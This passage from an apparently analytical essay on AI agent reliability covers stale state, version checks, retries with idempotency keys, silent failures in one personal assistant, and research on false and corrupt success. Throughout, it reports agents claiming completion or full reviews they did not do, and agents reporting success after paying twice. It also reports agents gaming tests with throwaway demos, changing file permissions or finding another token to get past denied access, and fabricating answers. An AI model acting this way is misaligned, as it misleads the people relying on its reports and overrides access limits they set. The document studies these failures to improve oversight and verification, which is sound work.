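Agents can also act on the wrong environment without choosing it. In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent ran in a folder whose settings file contained the production address, and Prisma used that address. The agent had not looked for production credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused a developer's automation to mix up which systems were real, so it erased the production system instead of the duplicates. As in the PocketOS deletion, the commands were valid, but the agent or its tools misidentified the target.

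### Experiments on state

These cases show how state errors happen, but not how often. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues looked for patterns in about 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Kimi-K2.5 and three small Qwen3 models. The runs came from four benchmarks covering customer service, tool use and household tasks in a text-based world. The researchers sorted failures into errors of planning and action, errors of monitoring and errors in evaluating the outcome, then linked each type to skills such as state tracking and self-correction. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, so they are unlikely to be quirks of one test.

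A label of this kind does not show what would have prevented the failure. The double remedy for the leaking kettle could count as poor state tracking, because the agent paid based on an old status, or as poor monitoring, because it did not check the status again. Either way, rereading the status just before paying would have prevented it.

In Serval's ledger experiment, the model never miscounted on its own but always kept a wrong count that Serval had planted. If the steps and runs were independent, the model's own error rate was below about 0.04% per step and the chance that a planted error persisted was above 86%, each with 95% confidence.

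The error rate stayed low only until Serval added irrelevant text to the history. An agent that tracks a value well in a short test therefore may not do so when long tool results fill its context. Error rates may also differ for stronger models.

### Reading again before writing

The simplest check is to read a record again just before acting on it. Suppose that staff change an order at random, on average once every five days. The chance that a copy is out of date after t days is then

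1 − e^(−t/5)

The chance that the order changes in the 21 minutes between the refund agent's search and its payment is about 0.3%. If the supervisor took a full day to approve the refund, the chance would be 18%. Reading the order again one second before paying would reduce the chance of missing a change to about one in 430,000.

The real risk is higher, because changes to an order are not random. A customer who has just written to complain is more likely than usual to phone as well. Still, the calculation shows that a second read is most useful after any long wait, whether for an approval, a customer's reply or a restart.

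A second read takes one more call, and it adds text to the context if the model has to see the result. To avoid adding that text unnecessarily, ordinary code can compare the old and new records and involve the model only if they differ. The check does not help if the agent is reading the wrong order, or if the clerk has recorded the replacement in a warehouse system that the agent never consults.

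### Version numbers

To prevent an agent from updating a record that has changed since it was read, the database can give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The agent reads order 5512 at version 7, and its later update takes effect only if the order is still at version 7. The clerk's change has made it version 8, so the database rejects the update. In tests by Zhi and colleagues, refusing to act on an object that had changed stopped all the wrong actions. GPT-5.5 was still wrong 60% of the time when told how old a result was.

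In the refund example, a version check on the final update would come too late, because the money has already gone. The agent has to claim the order first by changing its status to "refund in progress" only if the version is still 7. It then pays only if that change succeeds. If a run crashes between the two steps, the order stays locked, so somebody has to find and release abandoned claims.

When an update is rejected, the agent also has to reconsider it. If the runtime just fetches the new version number and resends the same update, it reintroduces the fault the check was meant to prevent. The version number covers only one record, so it would not change if the refund policy did.

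Prisma 8 applies the same idea to whole databases. Each database stores a marker for the version of its structure, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two do not match, the migration does not run. Madden writes that this stops migrations that a wrong settings file or address has pointed at the wrong database. That is true only if the wrong database is at a different version. A test copy and the live database often have the same structure, in which case a migration meant for one would run on the other. Prisma 8 also plans migrations without a shadow database, which removes the specific problem that Claude Opus 5 ran into.

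### Naming the environment

Requiring every call to name its environment adds one argument per call, and it would have helped in Wisp's case, where the address came from the folder and nobody had chosen it. But Claude Opus 5 did specify a database, and it was the live one. A long address doesn't clearly show whether the data stored there matters.

A stronger version stores a label such as "production" in the database itself, and the tool reads it before doing anything destructive, so the check doesn't depend on the agent identifying the target correctly. However, someone has to label every database correctly, and a copied database may keep its old label. An agent can also bypass the tool. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

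### Comparing records with the real state

A shop can also regularly compare its agent's records with its other systems. For refunds, a program could check each payment against the order database and the warehouse's list of replacements, which would reveal that the customer received both $40 and a new kettle. Prisma has a command that reports when a database no longer matches its recorded structure, including when someone has changed the database without using Prisma.

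These comparisons find errors after they have happened, so their value depends on how much can still be reversed. They need a source that the agent did not write. Checking the order record alone would reveal nothing after 10:22, because the agent had overwritten it. The comparisons also raise false alarms when two systems update at different speeds, and staff who see many false alarms may stop investigating real ones.

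### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of state that a run can return to. Several developers in the Hacker News discussion save their code to Git before each instruction to a coding agent. One says that Claude deleted a file by mistake but could recover it because it had instructions to save after every command. Another commenter warns that an agent can delete the Git folder as easily as any other.

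Built-in undo functions may restore less than users expect. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user reports that Undo did not restore files that an agent's command had emptied. Restoring from a checkpoint before an emergency is the only way to know what it covers.

Checkpoints take up storage, and a restore discards good changes along with bad ones. If the shop restored its database to 10:00, it would lose every order placed since then. Checkpoints also differ in which of the four places they save. A record like Letta's can recreate the agent, but the payment service keeps its own history. An agent restored to 10:20 would have an approved refund but no record of paying it. After a restore, the agent should therefore first reread the order and payment records.

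## Checking exception handling

If a payment call times out, the refund agent cannot tell whether the customer has received the refund, and what happens next depends on the exception handling. Failure handling was one of the more common fault categories in Shah and colleagues' bug reports, but bug reports rarely show how long an error went unnoticed or what the agent told people in the meantime.

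### What should happen when a step fails

| Part of the handling | In the refund run | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | The runtime records that the payment call failed | Code catches the error and returns an empty result |
| Keep the cause | The message "daily refund limit reached" stays attached to the error | Each layer replaces it with something vaguer |
| Retry or correct | The runtime sends the same request again | It retries for ever, or the shop pays twice |
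| Undo | The runtime releases its claim on order 5512 | The order stays locked |
| Stop or escalate | The run pauses and a clerk receives the error | A faulty guard lets the run continue |

The later parts of exception handling depend on the earlier ones. A program should retry when a payment service is busy but not when a refund limit is exhausted, so if it has lost the cause of the error, it has to guess whether to retry.

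### Twenty-two silent incidents in one system

Wu designed and operates a personal assistant, and in June 2026 published a study of such failures in it. The assistant runs on one Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, write digests and send them as chat messages, using models from eight providers. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 automatic checks of rules the system as a whole should obey.

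Between 9 April and 2 June, the study recorded 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, though the 13-hour minimum may not be exact, since the study also describes a nine-hour outage that three alarms missed. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived.

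| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the operating system | 1 | A monitoring script crashed on an invalid character and stayed dead for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places, so a filter was off for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | An alert arrived without its cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | A digest described a crisis that had not happened |
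| Missed operational step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

A failing backup caused the 60-day silence. macOS was blocking scheduled jobs from accessing an external disk, which took several weeks and six wrong explanations to discover. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

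### Swallowed errors and guards that let work continue

Code swallows an error when it catches the error and passes nothing on. In Wu's system, a program that summarised the rule checks counted the ones that failed but not the ones that crashed, so it reported that every rule held while some checks were not working at all. Another 67 checks ran no code for months, which was discovered only when a new check did not respond to a deliberate fault.

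A check "fails open" if work continues when the check breaks. An automated tool added a new check to eight job scripts but left out a line it needed, so the check crashed in all eight. Each time, an exception handler caught the crash and the job continued without the check.

The refund agent could have the same fault. If the code that compares the purchase date with the customer's message crashes, a fail-open design issues the refund anyway. A fail-closed design holds the refund, so customers wait whenever the check is broken. That delay is usually worth it for payments, but perhaps not for an optional summary.

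A fallback can also hide an error by producing output that looks normal. When the model call failed in a weekly review job, a simple text filter took over and sent out leftover headings as the review. The job's status file recorded that a model had written the review, and the output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### The 502 message that lost its cause

For two days running, the assistant's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had been failing, so a circuit breaker, code that stops calling a service after repeated failures, had sent requests to a backup provider. Jobs earlier in the day had already used up the backup's free quota. Wu traced how this explanation disappeared:

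| Component | What it did with the error |
|---|---|
| Backup provider | Gave the cause in the text of its response |
| Adapter | Wrapped the response in a general 502 error |
| Proxy | Read the error's short description and ignored the text |
| Client | Kept only the number and the standard phrase |

The alert reached a person, so this was not a silent failure in the everyday sense. The study includes it because the message didn't indicate whether to wait, pay for more quota or repair the code. Retrying that evening would not have helped. Each layer should have passed on the original cause along with its own message.

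### The encoding error that became a "platform crisis"

A more serious incident began in a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. A model first extracts findings from the notes in batches, and a second model call then combines the findings. Wu describes the following sequence:

1. One scraped text contained a malformed character. The program crashed while writing it into a request, which left the request cut off partway.
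2. The adapter rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote that message to the output channel from which the calling script read its results. Error messages therefore filled the cache that should have held findings.
4. The second model call received these messages as findings and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
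5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important fix was to redirect log messages to a separate error channel. Prompting the model not to invent facts would have been a weaker defence, because the model had no findings to work from.

The study counts four fabrications, but only two clearly fit its own description of errors turned into plausible text. In the second, the system had stored an old alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change the Mac's security settings. The other two were the weekly review, where a text filter produced the false result, and a digest that announced a software release that never happened. The model had inferred the release from an accurate but unlabelled list of research papers, not from an error.

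### The file that muted every reply

The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished handling an alert and saved a note that the task was complete in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, a name the runtime reserves for its own use. Any text in that file turns on a routine that instructs the model to send a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The program that delivers messages removes this acknowledgement before sending.

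The model therefore answered every message with the acknowledgement, and the user received nothing. Every component worked as designed, so the handlers had no exception to catch. A regular test message that expects a visible reply would have exposed the problem. The system now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to the reserved file.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of each incident into a trigger that sets it off, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. The three incidents can be divided as follows:

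| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented crisis | A malformed character | Log messages entered the results | The digest looked like any other |
| 502 message | An exhausted quota | Several jobs shared one backup | Later layers dropped the cause |
| Muted replies | A note in a reserved file | Any text in the file changed the model's instructions | The acknowledgement never reached the user |

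The argument for this division is that triggers, such as malformed characters, will keep arriving however many a developer removes, whereas the amplifiers and concealers are part of the system's design and limited in number. According to the study, whenever a failure recurred, the earlier repair had fixed only its trigger. In one case, a developer fixed a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others.

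The study reports that nearly every incident had all three layers. This is weak evidence that failures naturally have all three, because the incident report template required an entry for each layer. It is still useful to ask about each layer after a failure.

### The audit and the study's limits

Wu asked whether the automatic rule checks in place at the time could have prevented each of the first 15 incidents, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop it from recurring. The earlier checks would have prevented none, though they might have given partial warning of two. The new checks would stop 13 from recurring. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

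The zero may understate what the checks caught, since an incident caught in time would not have entered the sample. The 13 is a judgement about what the new checks would do, and it includes incidents they would only partly block. Still, the results suggest that automatic checks mainly prevent repeats, and that finding new kinds of failure requires other methods. In this system, reading the output as a user for half an hour a week continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

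The study covers a single system with an unusually attentive user, so its percentages may not apply to other agents. It includes only initially silent failures that somebody eventually noticed, so some failures may have stayed silent for longer than 60 days. The system's two operators, its owner and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper under the owner's supervision. The incident reports are public, which makes the counts easier to check than the classifications.

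### Retrying a timed-out refund

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending a customer $40 is not. An idempotency key makes the payment safe to repeat, because a repeated request with the same key only returns the first result.

| Time | Event | Paid without a key | Paid with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The runtime requests a $40 refund on order 5512 | $0 | $0 |
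| 10:00:02 | The service pays, but its reply is lost | $40 | $40 |
| 10:00:30 | The runtime stops waiting | $40 | $40 |
| 10:00:31 | The runtime sends the request again | $80 | $40 |

Looking up the payment before retrying would have worked here, but it doesn't always work. As *RetryBench* (2026) explains, a call that timed out may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without yet being visible to a lookup. Suppose the first request is waiting in a queue at 10:00:31. The agent finds no refund and sends a second request, and the service later pays both.

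Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on actions whose confirmation never arrived. Leading models instructed to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of cases when a lookup could show what had happened, 56% when the first request was still in progress, and 74% when the network had delivered the request twice. Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single payment unless there is a limit on how long a request can remain in progress.

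Offering a key for every such action lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had repeated an action, so the shop could not rely on them to reveal a double payment.

A key helps only if it stays the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds one from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time slot. The runtime has to store this key and reuse it, because if it recalculated the key for each attempt, a retry in the next time slot would look like a new request.

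*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another method, which calculates the key from selected fields and by default returns the earlier result if the same key appears again within 24 hours. Leaving out the "reason" field would stop a model from creating a new key by rewording the reason. But if the key contains only the order number and the amount, a customer owed two separate $10 refunds on the same order would receive only one, because the second call would return the first result.

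Keys also expire. A proposed internet standard lets each service decide how long to keep them, and *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest possible delay between attempts has to fit within that period. If the service keeps keys for 24 hours and the refund run resumes after 25, the retry can issue the refund a second time. Some interfaces do not require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout system whose ordinary web interface requires one while its Model Context Protocol version accepts calls without it.

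Retries need a limit as well. If a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing before each new attempt, three retries are enough 87.5% of the time and five are enough 97% of the time, so a low limit gives up few successes. Retries also multiply across layers. If the payment library, the runtime and the model each allow three attempts, one refund can produce 27 requests.

### SHIELDA's handling patterns

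SHIELDA is a design for choosing how an agent responds to an exception. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 kinds of exception. Eight arise in reasoning and planning, such as an ambiguous goal, and 18 arise in execution, such as an unavailable tool. The other ten, which include outdated memory, can arise in either phase.

When an exception occurs, SHIELDA classifies it and looks up one of 48 handling patterns. Each pattern has three parts:

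- Local handling deals with the failed operation, for example by retrying it or asking the user for clarification.
- Flow control determines whether the run continues, skips the step or stops.
- State recovery restores an earlier state, compensates for a side effect or leaves things as they are.

If the pattern does not work, SHIELDA passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup program.

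The only test is a case study with AutoPR, an agent that prepares changes to software on GitHub. The task was to add a named reviewer and state in the project's README file that somebody had requested a review. AutoPR planned to edit a protected automation file, and GitHub rejected the change. Retrying could not help, so the researchers traced the filename in the error message back to the plan. They gave AutoPR a new prompt that prohibited editing such files, and its second plan succeeded.

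The case shows why an execution error may need a new plan, but it is weak evidence that SHIELDA works. The researchers designed the task to provoke the error and did SHIELDA's monitoring by hand. GitHub's message also identified the file and the missing permission, which made the cause unusually easy to find.

The success is doubtful because the reviewer was a made-up user. AutoPR created a text file addressed to this user and changed the README to say that it had requested a review. Zhou and colleagues count this as achieving the goal, but nobody could have received the request. A better result would have been a message that the user did not exist.

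### How agents recover from tool errors

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested recovery on a larger scale. Four agents attempted 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, with nine types of fault. The table shows the results of 2,100 runs as percentages.

| Model | Correct answer | Honest failure | Wrong or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
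| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many wrong or unsupported answers. A team that compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

The rate of false answers depended heavily on the type of fault. Partial results led to false answers in 38.3% of runs. In one example, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission, the rate was 15.3%, and 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. When a lasting fault produced visible errors and the agent repeated the failing call three or more times, only 7.0% of runs ended in a false answer. The retries wasted time, but they suggest that the agent had noticed a problem.

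Kraishan found a similar gap in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values from tools as problems in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. After a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but rarely with identical arguments. A limit that counts only identical calls would miss most of these repeats.

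In that study, reasoning models noticed faults less often than otherwise similar models, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Their recovery rates were about the same, so they were not safer overall. The comparison covers only three pairs of models and may not hold for others.

Where an error appears in the conversation also affects how models respond to it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same errors in different places. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's result, five of the six models in their first experiment retried in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error into a separate note made those five respond correctly almost every time.

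However, removing the failed call from the history could do harm. When no retry could fix the error, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time if the conversation was unchanged. It stopped only 2% of the time when a note with advice replaced the failed call, but 100% of the time when the call stayed and the same note followed in a new message.

### Handling by the model and by fixed code

The case for using the model is strongest when the right response to an error depends on what the task means. If the order search finds nothing, the model can try another spelling or ask the customer for her order number. A programmer could not easily write a rule for every such case.

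An agent may try to get around a refusal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* allowed agents to change file permissions after the system had denied them access. This raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks from 9.7% to 81.9%. The study counts these runs as correct recoveries, but a company may have denied access deliberately. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also got past a credentials problem by finding another token.

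Fixed code is more reliable when the right response is known in advance. In the study by Woo and colleagues, code that recognised error messages and added advice raised success on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Software that had the exact type of each fault raised success by a further 16.8 points for small models and 18.5 for larger ones, so tools should label their own errors where possible.

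The same code also helped when a data service refused access to a coding agent. Without the code, the agent wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs despite having no data, but with it, the agent reported the problem in all 12. These tests used only six tasks, and the code had no measurable benefit on Kraishan's tasks. Its advice to retry temporary errors would also be dangerous for payments without a key, as Woo and colleagues acknowledge.

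Fixed code can spread its own mistakes. In Wu's system, a new retry function meant to cure one silent failure caused twenty scripts to stop partway without warning. It is therefore better to keep the fixed rules few and simple. The refund agent could divide the work as follows:

| Problem | Who handles it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The order search is busy | Code | Retry a few times with longer waits |
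| A payment times out | Code | Resend with the same key before it expires; otherwise hold the refund for a clerk |
| A date has the wrong format | Model | Correct the date and search again |
| No order matches | Model | Try another search or ask the customer |
| The service denies permission | Code, then model | Block further attempts; tell the customer about the delay |
| The error is unknown | Code | Hold the payment and send a clerk the original message |

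## Checking outputs and claims of completion

Exception handling only works when a step signals an error. The refund agent may finish a run without reporting an error and tell the customer that her $40 is on its way when no payment was sent. Catching this requires checking the agent's output, and different checks detect different problems.

### Five kinds of check

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. Each row describes a refund that passes one check and fails the next.

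| Check | What it compares | A refund that passes | What the next check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The output with a required form | The agent reports a $40 refund on order 5512, with every field filled in | The trace contains no payment call |
| Trace check | The agent's report with its recorded steps | It pays $50 on order 5512 and reports $50 | A test fails because the kettle cost $40 |
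| Test | The result with rules written beforehand | It pays $65, the full price, on order 5890 | An LLM judge notices that the customer asked about the kettle she bought in March |
| LLM judge | The whole run with the request | It requests $40 on order 5512, and the payment service reports success | The payment record contains no refund |
| Postcondition check | The outside system with what the customer asked for | It pays $40 on order 5512 without verifying the customer's identity | (No stronger check follows) |

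A trace check could catch the missing identity check in the last row, so a stronger check does not replace the weaker ones.

Schema checks are weak because models are good at producing output with the right form. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three models and found that the models sometimes replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative, which a schema check could accept.

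### Comparing the report with the trace

Checking an agent's report against its trace can catch claims of work it never did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs, usually because it claimed a full review and otherwise because it didn't mention the unread files.

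Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that some files still needed checking. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary work.

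Admissions of failure seem to need less checking than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, nine final reports contained statements that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

### False success

A trace can show that the agent called the payment service, but not that the refund went through. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the outside system shows that it has not. The study used 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. After each run, a program compared the state of the system with the expected state, and 1,730 runs failed.

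Advani labelled the failed runs by searching their final messages for set phrases. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as claims of completion, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" counted as honest failures. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, was labelled ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
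|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. The 616 false successes were 36% of failures but 6% of all runs. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent needs to know the share of completion claims that are false. That share was about 11% in airline tasks and 12% in retail tasks if every successful run ended with a completion claim, and higher if some did not.

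False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often concluded that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a test in which coding agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping applications. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels do not depend on the wording of a message. The agents recorded success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status.

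The AppWorld models were much older, however: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. Advani also excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded success whenever they finished, whatever the result. Agents with the other two designs recorded success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those records were false. This rate is so high partly because the agents failed most of their tasks, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

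### Does the telecom result show that verification works?

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer has tools too. The agent might ask her to change a setting on her phone, and she can then see whether the connection works. If it doesn't, she can contradict a false claim that the fault is fixed, which may be why false success was so rare in telecom.

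But the domains differ in other ways. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) describes a simulated customer whose behaviour depends closely on the state of the system, and a program that generates tasks from small components. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the 114 telecom tasks as involving technical support and joint troubleshooting. In such tasks, passing the customer to a human may be a more natural way to end a failed conversation. Agents also failed 11% of the telecom runs, compared with 22% in each of the other domains.

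Advani's phrase lists could also have affected the result. Several of the phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders, so the search might miss a claim such as "your data is working again". But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be about 21%, less than half the airline figure.

The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause is unknown. Advani treats the difference as an observation that needs testing in more settings, since telecom had only 15 false successes. A better test would run the same tasks with the customer's tools switched on and off.

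Verification also has to check whether the task is complete, because an agent can carry out each action correctly and still not complete it. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the share of failed runs in which it claimed completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but did not improve task success.

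### Why the judges did badly

Advani asked five LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) whether the agent had completed its task in a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random false success a higher score than a random true success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's final message.

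Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted confident language. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure. But removing the final message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Three judges also received the task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and their AUROC was still no higher than 0.63. This is the strongest evidence against the judges, because they could have compared those actions with the trace.

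The AppWorld results are much weaker evidence. Advani gave the judges 200 runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. All 200 had failed, so a perfect judge would have marked every run as failed and scored an AUROC of 0.5. The best score, 0.54, therefore does not show that the judges performed badly.

### Why counting words worked better

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs (a method called TF-IDF), and learns which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the version. It took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

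The classifier had learned from labelled runs on the same benchmark, whereas the judges had no examples. Part of the classifier's score may also come from recognising the domain, because telecom accounted for 44% of the successful runs but 2% of the false successes. If the test pooled all three domains, as it appears to have done, a program that could only tell telecom from the other two would have an AUROC of about 0.71. This shortcut would have helped the judges much less, because Advani balanced the judges' sample across domains.

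The labeling rules may also have made the classifier's task easier, because false successes had to contain a claim of completion and successful runs did not. But removing the 30 most informative words and phrases barely changed the classifier's score, which suggests that it did not depend on a few set phrases. A stricter test would compare false successes only with successful runs that end in similar claims.

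The table shows how the simplest version of the classifier performed on other kinds of data.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New models | 0.90 |
| New tasks in the same domains | 0.85 |
| Retail after training on airline, or the reverse | 0.70 |
| The same, with 50 examples of each class from the new domain | 0.79 |
| The same, with 100 examples of each class | 0.83 |

Extra examples made a decision-tree version worse, reducing its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. If 10% of a shop's runs were false successes, it would have to check about 1,000 runs to find 100 examples. The shop would need payment records to label those runs, and if it has them, it could check every refund the same way and might not need the classifier.

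Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes if the classifier ranked the runs and 13% if the best judge did. This comparison is misleading because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier ranked but about 45% of those the judge ranked. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes in its sample by flagging a tenth of the runs.

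### Corrupt success

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. If the refund agent pays the right $40 without verifying the customer's identity, a benchmark that checks only the payment will score the run as a success. False success occurs only in runs that the benchmark scores as failures. A postcondition check on the payment would catch a false success but not a corrupt one.

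Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 judged whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described the policy accurately, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A successful run counted as corrupt if it failed any of the six tests.

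| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the airline tasks, the share of successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had more successes than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but fewer once Cao and colleagues excluded runs with violations.

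All violations count equally in these percentages, although some agents took actions that the policy prohibited while others misquoted a rule but still reached the right result. In the airline tasks, 35% of GPT-5's violations were broken policies and another 30% were inaccurate statements about policy.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had received full marks on tau2-bench. That count depends on which rules are included. The model often wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which broke the benchmark's rules but would rarely harm a customer. A shop should therefore count skipped identity checks separately from minor format breaches.

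### Tests that agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write tests to check their own work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice on 500 real software problems. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in other ways too, so these results do not show that tests are useless.

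Chen and colleagues changed the instructions given to four models. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 problems, the same number as before, but it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write tests, Kimi solved 13 fewer problems and DeepSeek solved 9 fewer. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a loss of up to about six percentage points.

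The effect may be small partly because many of the test files check little. For all five models with enough test files to compare, commands that print a value outnumbered assertions, which stop the test if a value is wrong. For example, a test of the refund agent could print "refund: 65" and finish normally when the correct amount was 40, so the model would catch the error only by checking the printed value.

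Tests can also be wrong. In *REAgent* (2026), only 13% of the tests a model wrote without extra guidance were correct, meaning they reproduced the original bug and passed once it was properly fixed. A more structured method raised this to between 23% and 46%. Even imperfect tests can help, according to the same paper. In *SWE-Doctor* (Guo and Liu, 2026), an agent used several tests that reproduce a bug to diagnose it before writing a repair. On a difficult benchmark, it solved 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more problems than the agents it was compared with. This supports using tests to find the cause of a bug, which is different from using them to confirm that the work is finished.

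An agent may also pass a good test without doing the task. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to build a software library. When the agents could run the tests that would score them, they put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

### Premature claims by coding agents

Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that agents building software left out requirements and checked their own work poorly. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers in real use and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

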